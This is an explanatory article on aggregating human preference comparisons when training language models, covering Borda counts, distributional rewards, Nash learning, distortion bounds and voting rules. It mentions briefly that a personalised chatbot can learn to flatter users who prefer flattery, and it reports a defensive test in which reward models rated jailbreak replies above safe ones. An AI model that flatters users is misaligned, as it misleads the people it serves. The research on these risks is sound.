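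Their example is a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American programme for low-income students. Suppose these users make up 80% of the total, and that mentioning the grant makes a reply 1 point less useful to each of them and 10 points more useful to each of the other 20%. Mentioning the grant then raises usefulness by 1.2 points on average, but a reply that mentions it wins only 20% of comparisons with one that doesn't. A model trained on those comparisons will learn to leave the grant out.

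A Borda count uses where each person ranks an option, not how much they care about it. The Borda order matches the order of average utility when the differences between people affect every option's utility in the same way, apart from chance. But Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover the average-utility order from people's comparisons of options, even with unlimited data. They also note that giving more weight to extreme preferences could be dangerous, so ignoring the strength of preferences is sometimes an advantage.

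### Learning a spread of scores

Their remedy is to learn a distribution of utilities for each reply. In one version, the model gives each reply a mean μ and a standard deviation s, and predicts that people prefer reply a to reply b with probability

Φ((μ_a − μ_b) / √(s_a² + s_b²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A reply that wins about half its comparisons against both good and bad replies gets a large spread.

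Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this on a dataset that Anthropic collected in two parts. People chose the more helpful reply in one part and the less harmful reply in the other. The researchers measured how much of the variation in utility the replies explained. The share was 0.89 for the helpfulness data and 0.77 for the harmlessness data, but 0.53 for the combined data. The model detected the mixture of aims without labels showing which aim applied to each comparison.

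The researchers then tested reward models on jailbreaks, prompts designed to make a chatbot give a harmful reply. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data scored the harmful reply above the safe one 25% of the time. The researchers then scored each reply by a pessimistic estimate, the utility it had only a 1% chance of falling below. In their most successful version, this reduced the rate to 13%, while accuracy at judging helpfulness fell from 68% to 66%.

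A pessimistic estimate suits cases where disagreement signals danger. It would be a poor way to recommend couches, because it penalises any couch that some people love and others hate. The spread also combines error with differences in taste, so a wide spread doesn't show whether people disagree or find the question hard.

### When majorities go round in a circle

Suppose instead that three equal groups rank the couches A > B > C, B > C > A, and C > A > B. Two thirds of people prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. Each person is consistent, but the majorities form a cycle. Every couch wins equally often, so the fitted utilities are equal and the model predicts an even split on every pair.

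*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a result that the chance of a cycle approaches 100% as the number of annotators grows. This presumably also requires many options. When many annotators rank three options at random, the chance is about 9%. With thousands of possible replies, a cycle is much more likely, but it may involve only replies that nobody would want a model to give.

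Cycles can also help identify the source of disagreement. *TASTE* (2026), which collected designers' judgements of AI-generated graphics, compares the number of cycles with the number that random rankings would produce. A weak shared ranking with individual errors produces fewer cycles than random rankings do, while groups with clashing tastes can produce more.

### A policy that no other policy beats

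A cycle has no Condorcet winner, but a program can still avoid losing by choosing at random. If it shows each couch a third of the time, people will prefer its choice to any particular couch half the time. *Contextual Dueling Bandits* (Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues, 2015) uses the term "von Neumann winner" for a random mixture that wins at least half its comparisons with every rival. One always exists, by John von Neumann's theorem about games between two players with opposed interests. If there is a Condorcet winner, the mixture consists of that option alone, so in the 55/45 example the program always shows A. Adding copies of an option doesn't weaken the guarantee.

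Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, applied this idea to language models. They trained a network that reads two replies together and predicts what share of people would prefer the first, instead of scoring each reply separately. This network can represent a cycle of preferences, which a single score cannot. They then trained the language model to compete against a blend of its current and starting versions, with the predicted preference as its reward.

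The resulting policy is also less sensitive to small changes in the population. Suppose the three groups in the cycle make up 34%, 33% and 33% of people. The Borda count now puts A slightly ahead, and a policy that only maximised the fitted utility would always choose A. The von Neumann winner chooses A, B and C with probabilities of 34%, 32% and 34%. The divergence penalty makes this contrast smaller in practice. With β at 0.02, as in InstructGPT, and a starting model that chooses all three equally often, the optimal policy would choose A about 56% of the time.

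In a summarisation test, a language model acting as judge chose summaries from the best version of Nash learning over those from ordinary RLHF about 60% of the time. Munos and colleagues caution that this doesn't show their method is superior, because the two methods used different learned models of preference.

Nash learning guarantees a majority of wins, which doesn't protect minorities. If the 80% always preferred not to read about the Pell Grant, the trained model would never mention it. The model may also give different answers to the same question, and the program has to compare pairs of replies throughout training.

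### How much average utility a method can lose

Gölz and colleagues measured the loss from pooling by its distortion, the worst-case ratio of the best possible average utility to the average utility a method achieves. They put everyone's utilities on a scale from 0 to 1. In their model, a person prefers an option with utility a to one with utility b with a probability equal to the logistic function of k(a − b), where k measures how reliably people choose what they like better.

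If each person answers one question, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(k/2) · (1 + exp(−k)) / (1 − exp(−k))

The reason is that choices convey little about how strong a preference is. Suppose k is 5 and there are many options. For 20% of people, one special option has a utility of 1 and the others have 0. For the remaining 80%, the special option has a utility of 0 and the others have 0.1. The minority almost always chooses the special option and the majority chooses it 38% of the time, so overall it wins half its comparisons. The other options also split evenly among themselves, so no amount of comparison data can identify the special option, although its average utility is about 2.5 times that of any other.

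Without a penalty for moving away from a starting model, the Borda count's distortion is at most the square of the distortion that no method can avoid.

| k | Chance of choosing an option worth 1 over one worth 0 | Distortion no method can avoid | Upper limit for Borda |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

For large k, the worst case for Borda is at least about k, twice the unavoidable figure. Nash learning achieves the unavoidable figure exactly. But these results describe only worst cases, and they assume that one person's 0.5 equals another's, which comparisons can't confirm.

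Keeping the policy near a starting model can make the distortion of RLHF grow exponentially in k. Gölz and colleagues give an example in which nearly all comparisons involve a reply that the starting model almost never writes, so the fitted utilities are least accurate for the replies it does write. Oko, Ulichney and colleagues showed in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* that this mismatch causes the exponential growth. When the compared replies come from the starting model, the distortion of RLHF with limits on the learned reward grows only linearly in k. Developers can therefore avoid much of this distortion by asking people to compare replies their model actually gives.

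### Separate models for groups or individuals

In the 55/45 example, a shop could show A to the larger group and B to the smaller one, and everyone would get their first choice. Choosing by group can beat every method that treats all users alike. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) gives an example with two replies, where half the users value only the first and the other half value only the second. Any policy that ignores a user's type has an average utility of one half, while one that knows the type can reach 1.

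People belong to several groups at once, and ten overlapping groups can form up to 1,024 combinations. Training a separate model for each combination would leave most models with very little data. Brodkey and colleagues instead train one policy that takes group membership as an input and needs only one comparison per person. As data accumulate, it achieves Gölz and colleagues' best possible bound for every named group. Brodkey and colleagues tested it on comparisons simulated from people's ratings of four coffees. The average distortion for the worst-off group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning.

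The program needs a record of each user's groups during training and afterwards, and somebody has to decide which groups to name. To get the same error bound for a group that makes up 1% of users as for the whole population, the program needs about 100 times as many users. It still pools people who differ within a group.

A model for one person avoids pooling different people's preferences but needs many answers from that person. It may also learn preferences that a developer would rather not serve. For example, someone who consistently chooses flattering replies would get a more flattering chatbot.

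### Voting rules for a shared result

Some outputs have to be the same for everyone, such as the picture on a website's front page. Somebody then has to choose a rule for combining people's preferences, and different rules give different results even in the small examples above.

| Rule | 55/45 example | Three equal groups |
|---|---|---|
| Borda count, as in an ordinary fitted score | B | Tie |
| Copeland's rule, using majority verdicts | A | Tie |
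| Von Neumann winner | A | One third each |
| First choice of a randomly chosen person | A 55%, B 45% | One third each |

People who know the rule may be able to exploit it. Under the Borda count, if 36 of the 55 people per hundred who prefer A falsely rank C above B, B's score falls from 1.45 to 1.09 and A wins with 1.10. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) studies rules under which lying never helps. Its main example is to pick one person at random and adopt their favourite. Under that rule, an option that everybody ranks second never wins, and a person with unusual preferences may decide the result.

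Another approach, MaxMin-RLHF, trains a model to make the worst-off group as well off as possible. Suppose a first choice is worth 2 points, a second choice 1 and a third choice 0. In the 55/45 example, the best mixture for the worst-off group is A a third of the time and B two thirds, which gives both groups an average of 1.33 points. The mixture would be the same if the smaller group were only 1% of people. This protects minorities, but it can give a very small group a lot of influence. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) lists MaxMin-RLHF and Nash learning among the alternatives to pooling, and notes that some of the work connecting training methods to voting rules is not yet settled practice.

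Developers can also choose a voting rule through the loss they use in training. *Differential Voting* (2026) designs losses that reproduce different rules and analyses which standard conditions each one meets. No loss can meet them all, because the economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that with three or more options, no method of combining rankings into one can always respect unanimous preferences, order each pair without regard to other options, and prevent one person from deciding everything. The Borda count does not order each pair without regard to other options, which is why the amount of C could decide between A and B.
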